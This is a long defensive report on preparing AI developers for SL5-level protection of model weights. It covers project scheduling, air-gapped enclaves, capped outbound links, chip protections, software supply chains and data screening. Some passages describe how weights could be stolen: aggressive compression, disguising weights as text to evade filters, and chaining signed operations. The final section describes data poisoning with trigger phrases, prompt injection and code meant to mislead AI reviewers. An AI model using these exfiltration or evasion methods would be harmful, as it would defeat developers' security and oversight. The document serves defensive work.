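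A separate NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), examines threats to the computing systems used to train and run models. It builds on earlier NIST work on supercomputers, including *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft leaves buildings, the site perimeter, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related initiative.

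The draft therefore omits most of the slowest work, which Thiergart and colleagues chose to begin with. The omission is reasonable for an agency writing general guidance, but a developer that waited for NIST before planning its buildings or vetting its staff could lose a year or more.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a company needs five jobs to reach its target level. The durations here are invented.

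| Job | Months | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Put up the building | 24 | Immediately |
| Install the equipment | 3 | The building is finished |
| Vet the staff | 9 | Immediately |
| Move the work | 4 | The equipment is in and the staff are vetted |
| Test everything | 1 | The move is complete |

A job finishes after its own duration plus the wait for the last job it depends on. Building and equipment take 27 months, and vetting takes 9 months alongside them, so the move can begin after 27 months. The whole upgrade takes

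max(24 + 3, 9) + 4 + 1 = 32 months.

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent jobs the critical path. Here it runs from the building through the equipment and the move to the test. Finishing some jobs before the trigger shortens the activation time, but only if they are on that path:

| Finished before the trigger | Activation time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 months |
| Vetting | 32 months |
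| Building | 14 months |
| Building and equipment | 14 months |
| Building and vetting | 8 months |
| Building, equipment and vetting | 5 months |

Vetting the staff early saves no time by itself, because they would still have to wait for the building. Once the building is ready, vetting is the longest job left before the move, so installing the equipment early saves no time until the vetting is done too.

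If the company wants an activation time of six months, it has to finish all or nearly all of the three jobs in advance, because moving and testing take five months and leave only one for everything else. Installing the equipment takes only three months, but it is a long-lead measure in this plan because so much work has to follow it. A company that looked only at the length of each job would probably miss this.

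The preparatory jobs can start at different times. If construction starts in January 2027, the building will be finished at the end of 2028 and the equipment installed by the end of March 2029. Vetting can start in July 2028 and finish when the equipment is installed. Starting vetting much earlier would waste some effort, because people leave and old checks become less reliable. This company would have its five-month option in the spring of 2029, within the SL5 Standard's target period of 2028 to 2029.

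Unfinished preparation helps too. If the trigger came in January 2028, halfway through construction, the company would need another 12 months for the building, 3 for the equipment and 5 for the move and test. The total, 20 months, is far too long for a six-month target but a year less than if the company had not begun building.

How much a delay matters depends on what is already done. If vetting takes 15 months instead of 9, an unprepared company still needs 32 months, but one with its building ready needs 20 instead of 14. A company should therefore recalculate the critical path whenever it finishes a major job.

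It should also allow some margin, especially where several jobs must finish before the next can start. If five jobs each have a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. The one month for testing is also optimistic, since it assumes the tests find nothing that takes long to fix.

Published estimates for SL5 as a whole are too rough to replace a company's own schedule. In May 2025, Thiergart said the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years, but this described its urgency, not how long it would take to build. A proposal from IFP, a US think tank, calls for a national effort on AI security over two to three years, partly to make SL5 an option. Contractors, chip suppliers and vetting firms can give a company better figures for its own jobs. The company should ask each of them for a likely duration and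 a bad-case duration, measured from the decision to go ahead until the result is ready to use. For a building, this includes permits and official approval as well as construction.

### Leaving work to future AI

Some of these durations may shrink as AI improves. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that a company can't wait until it needs SL5 to start working on it, because completing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. But he also expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary. He therefore suggests that companies concentrate for now on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that will let AI do other security projects later. He acknowledges that he is passing on impressions from conversations with security people and doesn't know the details of costs or timing.

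Construction is an example of work to do first, since a better model can't make a permit office or a building crew much faster. Vetting is another, because it depends on people outside the company answering questions. To prepare for later automation, a company could write exact requirements and automatic tests for its security software. Models could then rewrite the software and check their results against the tests.

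Waiting could save the most time on software work. If AI keeps improving at software as fast as METR has measured, a job that takes a team a year today may take far less time in 2028. But even a large speedup may not be enough. Suppose the company in the example also needs 12 months of software work before the move, and has everything else ready. Its activation time would be 17 months. If AI made the software work six times faster, it would take two months and the activation time would fall to seven months, still a month too long. To reach six months, AI would have to make the work 12 times faster.

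Models may speed up testing less than they speed up writing code. Brundage warned in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that confidential computing will be hard to trust against serious attackers without widespread, well-funded testing before use. The same concern applies to security software that a model writes a few weeks before a move. Models can help test it, but they may overlook the kinds of mistakes they make, and some faults appear only after long use. The software may also have to contain the model that wrote it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, so the company would need an independent check on that code, which takes more time.

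If a company waits, a thief may also exploit today's weaknesses before the automated work begins. Stein-Perlman's plan relies on a gap between the arrival of models that can do the security work and models that need SL5. He would want SL5 by the time AI is as useful to a company as making its employees ten times faster. Security engineering and AI research are both largely software work, so a model that transforms one may soon transform the other. The gap could be only a few months, and the company would spend it running a very valuable model on its old, weaker systems.

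These objections don't affect the buildings, the chips or the vetting, which both sides would start now. For software, a company should plan around the speeds it can achieve today and treat any later speedup as extra margin. It can reasonably leave a job for future models if automatic tests can check the result and waiting doesn't leave a weakness that a thief could use now. Waiting to rewrite the software that handles the weights every day would leave such a weakness, so the company should start on it with the models it already has.

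## Preparing buildings and networks

The secure building usually comes first, because it has to house the chips, the network and many of the staff. But its layout depends on how many isolated areas the network will have, what passes between them and how much data may leave. A company therefore has to settle the outline of its network before an architect can design much of the building.

### The network behind the air gap

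The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts all work on a company's most sensitive models on one air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can cover several buildings, including a city office, as long as every room with access meets the same kind of physical rules as the data center. Researchers could use it from San Francisco, which would ease Thiergart's worry about asking engineers to live in the desert.

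The Weight Enclaves are smaller isolated areas within this network that hold the weights. Any work that has to read the weights directly runs there, including training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and research into the model's inner workings. Everything else, including work with less sensitive models, stays on the wider network. An intruder who gets onto the wider network, perhaps with help from a bribed researcher, still has to cross a second boundary to reach the weights.

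A researcher who wanted to try a new training method would go through these steps:

1. Outside data, such as new training text, goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic tools screen it for hidden attacks, and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag.
2. The researcher writes and tries out the code on the wider network, where the rules are looser. AI models can run their own experiments there too, on confined machines with few privileges.
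3. The company tests the finished code and adds a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone changes the code afterward. Only then can the code enter the enclave, where the AI chips refuse to run anything unsigned.
4. The results leave the enclave over a link whose speed is capped by hardware.

The first step is the least reliable. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers, and they want developers to pay for research into better methods. The third step will probably annoy researchers most, because nobody may write or edit programs interactively inside the enclave. Someone whose training run fails has to write the fix outside, test it, get it signed and send it in. A company can start working this way on its present network, long before it has a secure building, and find out how much time the signing process takes.

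Cables between sites run through places that the company doesn't control. At each end of such a link, the standard requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so a flaw or planted weakness in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The idea comes from the NSA, which calls it the "Rule of Two". The drawback is that the sites lose contact if either device fails and blocks traffic, as a secure device should. The draft doesn't specify how to arrange spares.

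Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area must travel in hardened conduit with alarms, even when it is encrypted. The usual US rules for secret rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

### How slowly data should leave

The cap on outgoing data works because weights are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have taken more than that over the network by any method. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that such a cap might protect weights even from someone in full control of the servers that run the model. The cap has to be in hardware, because an intruder with that control could switch off a software limit on the servers.

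Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the link carries 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days, even if the thief used the whole link day and night.

A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need about 58 days instead of 231. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that a thief could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, partly because a thief can tolerate slow and awkward decompression. That would reduce the time needed to about 14 days at the low end of the range and just over two days at the high end.

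A company should therefore work backward from the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief. If S is the size of the weights, c the number of times a thief can shrink them and t the time the company wants to hold out, the cap should be no higher than

S ÷ (c × t).

To keep 2 terabytes from being copied out within a year, even if compressed a hundredfold, the cap on outgoing data would have to be about 630 bytes a second. That is 55 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words of plain text. A thousand researchers could each read 9,000 words of answers a day, which is probably enough for people, but the cap would be far too low for thousands of AI agents passing code and results across the boundary around the clock.

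Thiergart and colleagues tell each company to set its own cap on outgoing data, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, rather than giving a specific number. They warn that the method fails unless the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave.

The delay gives defenders time to notice a theft, and it makes the stolen model older by the time the thief has all of it. The first benefit is doubtful against a leading state, whose intruders usually stay hidden for years. A cap that delays them by 14 days, or even 231, won't stop them unless something else reveals the theft.

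Researchers have proposed two ways to make theft over a capped link easier to detect. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) suggests having a language model check whether outgoing data reads like ordinary text, which raw weights would not. Even if the company let 1 gigabyte a day through unchecked, 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights would take 2,000 days to leave. But a careful thief could disguise weights as plausible text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this by checking whether outgoing answers match what the model would have produced. The paper aims to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and presents the method as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5.

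None of these measures helps against someone who carries a drive out of the building, and a cap on outbound data does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit on a page.

### Whether a cap gets in the way

Much of the disagreement among RAND's experts about whether these caps harm legitimate work comes down to what the model is for.

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about serving customers under a cap on outbound data, Roy Rinberg estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. A cap high enough for that much traffic would let a whole model out in about a day.

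A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected that a thief who filled the link would block every customer's request for 24 hours, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only the spare capacity the company keeps for busy periods. The reply accepted this and said the cap was meant to turn a near-instant theft into one that lasts long enough for people to respond.

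The objection is right, but the cap is still too loose to protect a large public service. If the company keeps 20 percent of that daily traffic as spare capacity, a thief avoiding notice can take 0.2 terabytes a day and have the model in five days. Sixteenfold compression would cut that to seven and a half hours.

Text compresses well, so a company can lower the cap by compressing answers before they cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes much further and proposes the tightest caps for the most capable models. A weaker model outside the boundary would write the full reply, and the strong model inside would only answer its questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, each answer is one bit.

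Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar approach for research, in which the strong model sends out a short experiment plan and less capable models outside carry it out. They also suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its output, since the reasoning can be longer than the answer. For products that include images or sound, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* proposes keeping the language model on servers physically separate from those that assemble the final output, so that only the language model's own output has to cross the slow link.

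A strict cap on outgoing data looks tolerable for a company that uses its best model mostly internally and mostly for text, but not for one that sells the same model to millions of people. Most developers do both, and few can know how much data their internal work needs to send until they measure it. A developer could start recording traffic at the boundary now and continue for a few months before imposing any cap. The records would also show which teams need to move their work inside the enclave.

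### The building

Thiergart and colleagues take most of their building rules from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms that hold secret intelligence. They use "Red Zone" for an area where protected information may be stored or processed, and "Black Zone" for an area with no network path to that information. The same building can contain both.

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, built to keep conversations from being overheard outside. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Interlocking doors at every entrance and exit keep anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Fences and controlled areas around the zone give guards a chance to catch an intruder earlier, so the company has to consider them when it chooses the site.

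Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Under the intelligence rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if all secret material is locked in approved containers when the room is empty, and within 5 minutes otherwise. A hall full of running servers presumably falls under the 5-minute rule, so a data center far from any town would need its own guards day and night.

Computers give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and a nearby listener may be able to use these to reconstruct what the computers are processing. US agencies call the protection against this TEMPEST. A Red Zone therefore needs metal shielding to block radio signals, equipment to smooth its power supply, and shielded enclosures for the racks that process the protected models. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are banned there.

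A data center is much harder to shield than an office where analysts read documents. Every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the wall is a possible leak, and AI chips need a lot of power and cooling. This is a strong reason to design the shielding into the building, as the standard calls for wherever practicable.

Companies don't have to adopt all of ICD 705. How much they need depends on whether they mainly want to prevent theft of the weights and keys, or also to prevent sabotage and protect their algorithms. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how strong the shielding must be, or how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. A contractor would have trouble giving a firm price or date without those answers.

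### Construction time and self-certification

The 24 months for a building in the earlier worked schedule was an invented figure. The SL5 Standard gives no times for construction or accreditation (official approval that a room meets the rules). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some measures against highly capable states might require "years of preparation."

To estimate how long a secure data hall will take to build, a company could ask contractors who have built accredited rooms for the full history of each project, with separate times for design, permits, construction, shielding tests and approval. The shielding tests deserve particular attention, since a leak found at the end may mean opening finished walls. Construction times for ordinary secure offices would be a poor guide because a data hall needs more power and cooling.

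The SL5 Standard shortens the last stage by letting the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager approve the company's own rooms. In the intelligence system, a government official makes that decision.

Thiergart and colleagues list whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question. The doubt seems justified, because the person who signs works for the company that paid for the building, and the company may need the signature in the same month that a dangerous model is ready. A government inspector may also know of secret attack methods that a private security officer does not.

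Self-certification is still better than no inspection, and it avoids waiting for a government agency. The company can make it more credible by having someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result inspect the building when it is finished, well before any trigger. This leaves time to fix what the inspector finds.

### Training across several sites

Developers increasingly want to spread large training runs over several data centers, because a single site may not have enough power. The SL5 Standard makes this very difficult, because each Weight Enclave has to be in one building and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the capped link has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives.

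In ordinary distributed training, the sites keep exchanging updates so that they all work on the same version of the model. If one set of updates were 2 terabytes, the size of the weights in the earlier example, sending it at 100 kilobytes a second would take 231 days. A courier could deliver that much data once a day, but each site would still have to work on its own version of the model for a day between deliveries.

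Thiergart and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from how well it does, might tolerate this. They suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that the sites could perhaps work separately all day and combine their updates overnight.

A direct encrypted link would solve the practical problem, but they are not sure that any long-distance connection can be secured against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They have the same doubt about the links between offices and the wider network, but those carry less valuable data, so a breach there would do less damage than one in a link between enclaves.

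Until someone settles this, a company that wants SL5 for training should plan for one site with enough power for its largest run. The alternative is to train across several less secure sites and move the finished model into an enclave afterward. That leaves the weights exposed throughout training, and a thief who copied them near the end would have a nearly finished model.

### RAND's sealed data center

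A site that only runs finished models avoids the problem of distributed training altogether. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes a site of this kind, built to SL5. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.)

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest. Data passes between parts through data diodes, devices that physically carry data in only one direction. A diode can be as simple as a fiber with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. If questions arrive through a diode, an intruder can't send weights out along that path. Answers still have to leave the site, so it would also need to limit how much data its outgoing link can carry.

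The design relies on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified, for its most critical components and for the rules its parts use to communicate. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple systems, so RAND limits each part to what it needs and plans everything together, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

RAND says that such a site can be built today with proven technologies. This claim covers much less than its 2024 statement that SL5 was not yet possible. The site runs a trained model with fixed software, and its designers can leave out everything that research and a large public service would require. The full SL5 network also has to support training and constantly changing code, and it depends on chip features that manufacturers don't yet offer.

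The claim also concerns a design that still needs detailed engineering. RAND recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so a developer shouldn't assume it could order one and have it working within a year.

These sites operate under severe restrictions, with limited connections to the outside, software that doesn't change and very little physical access. Comer and Young accepted much the same restrictions in their plan. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A developer couldn't improve its model there or offer it to ordinary customers, but it could keep a dangerous model secure and still get some use from it.

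### Build, upgrade or keep a small site

To prepare a site, a developer can build a full data center to the standard from the start, build an ordinary one with space and wiring for a later upgrade, or keep a small secure site for emergencies.

| Approach | Finished before the trigger | Left for afterward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full secure data center | The whole building, ideally with its equipment | Moving the work and testing | The company has to commit before the standard is settled |
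| Later upgrade | The structure, spare space and cable routes | Shielding, doors and alarms, then moving and testing | The upgrade may interrupt running computers |
| Small emergency site | A complete site with limited computing power | Moving the weights and deleting other copies | No room for training or normal service |

The full data center gives the shortest activation time for a company that wants to keep training. It also puts the most investment at risk, because the draft's rules for enclaves and shielding may still change.

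Leaving room for an upgrade is cheaper at first, but companies can easily overestimate how much can wait. On the earlier schedule, a six-month activation would leave only one month to fit the shielding, doors and alarms. If the hall is already full of computers, the company may also have to switch many of them off during work on the walls, just when its model has become most valuable. The company might be able to add interlocking doors, shielded racks and encryption devices late if it has ordered them in advance, but it can't leave the location, the outer barrier or the routes for power and cooling until then.

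MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* offers one argument for upgrading. It considers data centers whose owners may be trying to leak information, and argues that defenses are much cheaper and quicker to install if they are allowed to let through a few kilobits a second instead of nothing. At 10 kilobits a second, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 50 years, or six months with hundredfold compression.

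Lighter shielding may be good enough for the weights, but not for the keys that encrypt them. A typical key is 256 bits long, so it would leak in a fraction of a second, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt the weights. A company that relies on lighter shielding needs to keep its keys somewhere better protected, such as a small room built to the full standard.

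The small emergency site is probably the quickest of the three to finish, and a government that wanted one for its own purposes might share the cost. Copying 2 terabytes to an encrypted drive takes hours, so the company could have the weights at the site within days of deciding to use it. Finding and deleting every other copy would take longer, and the site would protect very little until that was done.

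For most developers, the best plan is probably to start with the small site and build the next large data center with a location, structure and shielding that meet the strictest likely version of the standard. The small site offers protection while the large one is under construction, and gives the company practice running a sealed system before much depends on it. The small site shouldn't be the whole plan, because a company with no other secure site would have to stop developing its best model to protect it, and its managers would be slow to give that order.

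## Preparing chips, software and suppliers

A shielded building keeps outsiders away from the computers, but an intruder can still take over a server inside through a software flaw. An ordinary server can read its AI chips' memory, including the weights, so the chips must prevent the server from reading the data they hold.

### What the chips have to do

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires five protections in every AI chip that works inside a Weight Enclave, the isolated area for systems that use the weights:

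| Protection | How it works | What it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity | The manufacturer embeds a secret key in the chip, where the server can't read it | A fake or substituted chip |
| Memory isolation | The chip itself controls which parts of its memory the server can read | An intruder in full control of the server |
| Encrypted links | Each chip encrypts whatever it sends to other chips | Someone tapping the connections between chips |
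| Tamper protection | The chip detects attempts to open or alter it and can erase its secrets | Someone who can touch the hardware |
| Code verification | The chip runs only signed programs and can prove which firmware it started with | Altered firmware and unapproved programs |

Together, these protections let a company load a model without trusting the server:

1. As the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
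2. The system that stores the weights checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the weights in encrypted form.
3. The chip blocks the server from part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights there.
4. The chip runs the model, exchanging encrypted data with other chips that have proved their identity in the same way.
5. The chip encrypts the results before it gives the server access to them.

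Because firmware carries out most of these steps, anyone who could replace it could switch off the other protections. So the chip has to reject any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if someone with full control of the server tries to install it. Someone who altered the chip at the factory could bypass all five protections, so Thiergart and colleagues want chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and manufacturing too.

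### What confidential computing covers today

On an ordinary processor, confidential computing creates a sealed virtual machine, whose memory the server's operating system can't read or change. AI work also requires sending data between that virtual machine and a separate AI chip. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes how newer AI chips support a protocol called SPDM, which allows this connection to be encrypted so that the operating system can't read the data.

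The company still has to trust the main processor. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the processor's protected environment rather than on the AI chip. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection could therefore get past the AI chip's too. Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. The Trusted Computing Group warns that even without a physical attack, a malicious server can sometimes use subtle leaks to work out or influence what happens inside the sealed machine.

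Signed code can also leak weights. Suppose a company approves one operation that copies data between areas of memory and another that sends finished answers to the server. An intruder who controls the order of operations could copy weights into the area that holds answers and then send them out. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this, and they see two promising remedies.

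One method is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory, the company doesn't have to trust the main processor, and the firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The other is to combine many small operations into a few larger programs, called fused kernels, and verify that these can't leak data either alone or in combination. A company can do this without a vendor's help, but its software becomes harder to write. Nobody has yet settled whether either method can support the full range of work in an enclave, from training to research into a model's inner workings.

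Anyone assessing a newer chip should therefore ask which component controls memory isolation, whether the chip encrypts its links to other chips, and whether the vendor promises protection against someone with physical access, because the label "supports confidential computing" doesn't specify any of these.

### Asking vendors early

Chipmakers have to include these features before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. A software update can't add a secret key or a tamper sensor to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop and that a buyer can't influence a design retroactively.

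If a chip feature took three years from first request to delivery, a company that asked for it in December 2026 would receive the chips at the end of 2029, when the SL5 Standard's target period ends. It would then still have to install and test them.

The purchase contract should require each feature and specify a test that the chips must pass before the buyer accepts them. Vendors are more likely to change a design if several large customers ask for the same change, so competing developers have a reason to agree on their requirements.

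In the meantime, a company can turn on the confidential computing features of the chips it already has. These protect against an intruder who controls the operating system, and RAND's scale calls for confidential computing at SL4 anyway. Turning them on also lets staff find out which programs slow down or stop working. To make up for weak tamper protection, the company can keep the chips in locked racks and let nobody work on them alone. The cap on outgoing data doesn't depend on the chip protections, so it is still useful if they all fail.

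### Why software takes longer than a few months

A chip that runs only signed code is no safer than the code the developer signs. If a developer signed its whole code base in the week of the trigger, it would also approve every flaw already in that code.

Finding those flaws is slow because research code changes constantly and relies on outside components, which often rely on others. Suppose a company uses 1,000 outside components, each updated every two months, and a careful review of an update takes two hours. Reviewing 500 updates a month would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working full time just to keep up with changes. With 100 components, the reviews would take 100 hours a month, which one person could manage.

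At SL5, RAND would accept only software that the company writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. But replacing everything else at short notice could make security worse. Fewer people will have looked for flaws in a newly written replacement than in a widely used component. Hiring many engineers to write replacements also gives more people a chance to plant malicious code.

Most of the work that needs an early start is routine. The company first needs an inventory showing each component's version, who maintains it, which programs use it, and whether any of those programs can read the weights. It can then remove components that nobody needs and replace those it uses only for a small function. Well-tested components that do something difficult, such as encryption, are usually worth keeping.

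Next, the company should control how source code becomes a working program. It can store its own copies of the source, build each program on two separately managed machines, and sign the result only if the two versions match. This makes it much harder for an intruder on one build machine to tamper with the program. Some programs come out slightly different each time they are built, for harmless reasons, and fixing that can take months across a large code base. For critical components that a company develops itself, Thiergart and colleagues also want it to keep the source, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain those components later.

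The most valuable step is probably to reduce the number of programs that can access the decrypted weights. If only the software that loads a model, runs it and outputs its answers has access, the company can examine that small amount of code very thoroughly and allow faster changes to the rest. Chips that prevent the server from accessing their memory also help, because the company then doesn't have to trust the server's operating system.

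### How much AI agents speed this up

Two large rewrites in 2026 give real figures for how quickly AI can replace existing software. Both translated a working program from another language into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes leading the port of the software that runs GitHub's coding agent.

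| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of the old code | More than 800,000 lines of the new code |
| Time | 11 days until the new code replaced the old in the main version | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer | One main engineer, plus colleagues on connections, builds and review |
| The engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

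Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tested the approach on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner mostly watched the output, and when he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

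GitHub moved its Copilot runtime to Rust in 128 batches while it kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub publicly credited the port to one engineer and a team of AI agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, wrote that this was true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues also built connections to other software and reviewed the work. He added that no human had read all 800,000 lines.

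Bun's port took 11 days, about 33 times faster than the year Sumner estimated. The speedup is about eight times if we count the time until the software was in everyday use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the new Bun on June 17, 45 days after the port began. GitHub took 14.5 weeks, 3.6 to 7.2 times faster than the one to two years in Toub's estimate.

In the earlier worked example, 12 months of software work came before five months of moving and testing, and the company wanted to finish within six months. The whole job would take 6.7 to 8.3 months with GitHub's speedup, or 6.5 months with Bun's eightfold speedup. Both speedups rest on engineers' guesses about how long their own projects would otherwise have taken, and the engineers work for companies that sell AI coding tools. The speedups are impressive, but a company that waits for the trigger would still finish slightly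 late.

A company that waits may also be unable to use the model it was counting on. Gergely reported in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made the model used for Bun's port unavailable when he met Sumner.

### Why a port is easier than proving a system secure

Developers who port a program to another language have a working version to match. The software engineer Danjou calls porting a translation rather than a reinvention, because the old program and its tests already contain the decisions. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI to port about 25,000 lines in two weeks and checked that the old and new versions gave byte-for-byte identical output. Bun's existing tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they also worked on the new code, making over a million checks on each main type of computer.

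There is no reference program against which to test whether new software is secure. Tests can show that it behaves like the old software on a million inputs, but an attacker looks for an input that nobody tested. The old software may also have had the same weakness.

Bun's port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and some of them would worry a security engineer. One put a necessary action inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of release versions, so the action ran in the debugging version but not in the release version. This only broke a feature for web developers, but if the same mistake had removed an access check, the release version would have lacked a protection that worked in testing.

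Claude also copied an old error that could make the program write past the end of a list, but in the new version Rust stopped the program instead of letting it overwrite other memory. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind, so a port to Rust can improve security even if nobody finds the original mistake. This protection is incomplete in Bun because about 4 percent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe" and much of the rest of the program still consists of C and C++ libraries.

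Checking continued long after the 11 days. By July 8, Bun's team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and tested its file-parsing code on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found that the Rust version still had no numbered release as of July 27. Open proposals from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This suggests that AI was proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them, though the backlog doesn't measure how many faults the code had.

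van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, criticized a goal from a Microsoft job advertisement: "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." He thought it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize millions of lines in months. The Bun port suggests that the writing can go that fast when the tests are good. His warning still applies to security work, where the tests are the part that's missing.

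This is another reason to port the small set of weight-handling programs now. A developer can then spend the months before the trigger attacking the new code, running it every day and letting outsiders examine it.

### Suppliers and spare parts

Security also depends on companies that the developer doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues want an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much harm each could do, with continuing checks on all of them. The same security terms should apply to the suppliers' own suppliers, and the developer should look further up the supply chain too. Each layer takes time, because a supplier has to agree to new terms and then get its own suppliers to accept them. A developer has more power to insist on these terms before it signs a large order than during an emergency.

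For critical hardware, the standard calls for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. For AI chips, it also requires the buyer to test a sample of each purchase to check that the server can't read protected memory, the chip's proof of identity is valid, and the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

A sample is good at finding a feature that doesn't work, because the fault will be in every chip. It is bad at finding a few chips that someone has altered. If a fraction f of the chips are bad and the company tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

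1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of the chips are bad, testing 300 randomly chosen chips has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad chip. If an attacker has altered only 10 chips out of 100,000, the chance falls to about 3 percent, and the test may still miss a well-hidden change. The company therefore also needs to protect chips in transit, such as with seals and guarded shipping, and should avoid telling a supplier which chips will go into the enclave.

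Buying spare parts in advance avoids a rushed order after the trigger, when deliveries may be slow and an attacker may expect them. None of the standard's nine supply chain controls requires a stockpile, but the case for one is strong at an isolated site, where every new part gives an attacker a possible way in. Suppose a site has 10,000 AI chips and 5 percent fail each year. It would need about 1,000 spares for two years, plus some extra in case more fail than expected. A defect that affects a whole batch could use up the spares much faster.

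Spares need the same guards and inspections as the chips in use, since an attacker could alter a part in storage. They also need firmware updates, or the company may install a chip with a flaw that an earlier update had fixed. The store should also include network equipment, encryption devices and power supplies, because a site can stop working for lack of any of them. Shielded racks are worth ordering early because most data center suppliers probably don't stock ones that meet the standard, which calls for cutting radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

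### Outside data

Training data is also a supply, and it can carry attacks that no virus scanner recognizes. Someone could plant text on the web that teaches a model a hidden behavior that only a certain phrase triggers. Other attacks work after training, through a prompt or document that makes the model ignore its instructions. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of code written to mislead the AI systems that review it. An attacker might combine these methods, hiding a flaw in a software component and poisoning the training data of the model meant to find it.

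The standard therefore treats such content as malicious code. It requires screening for everything a model might take in, including images, audio and configuration files, with stricter limits for riskier material such as training data. If the tools flag one document in 1,000 from a collection of a billion, people have to read a million documents. At a minute each, that is more than nine years of work for one person.

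Because screening will miss some attacks, a company should prepare to screen its data more than once. Under the standard, it would keep samples of detected attacks and record which version of the tools checked each piece of data. When the tools improve, it can recheck data it accepted earlier. It can start now by storing its main training collections, with a note of each part's source and a fingerprint that reveals later changes.

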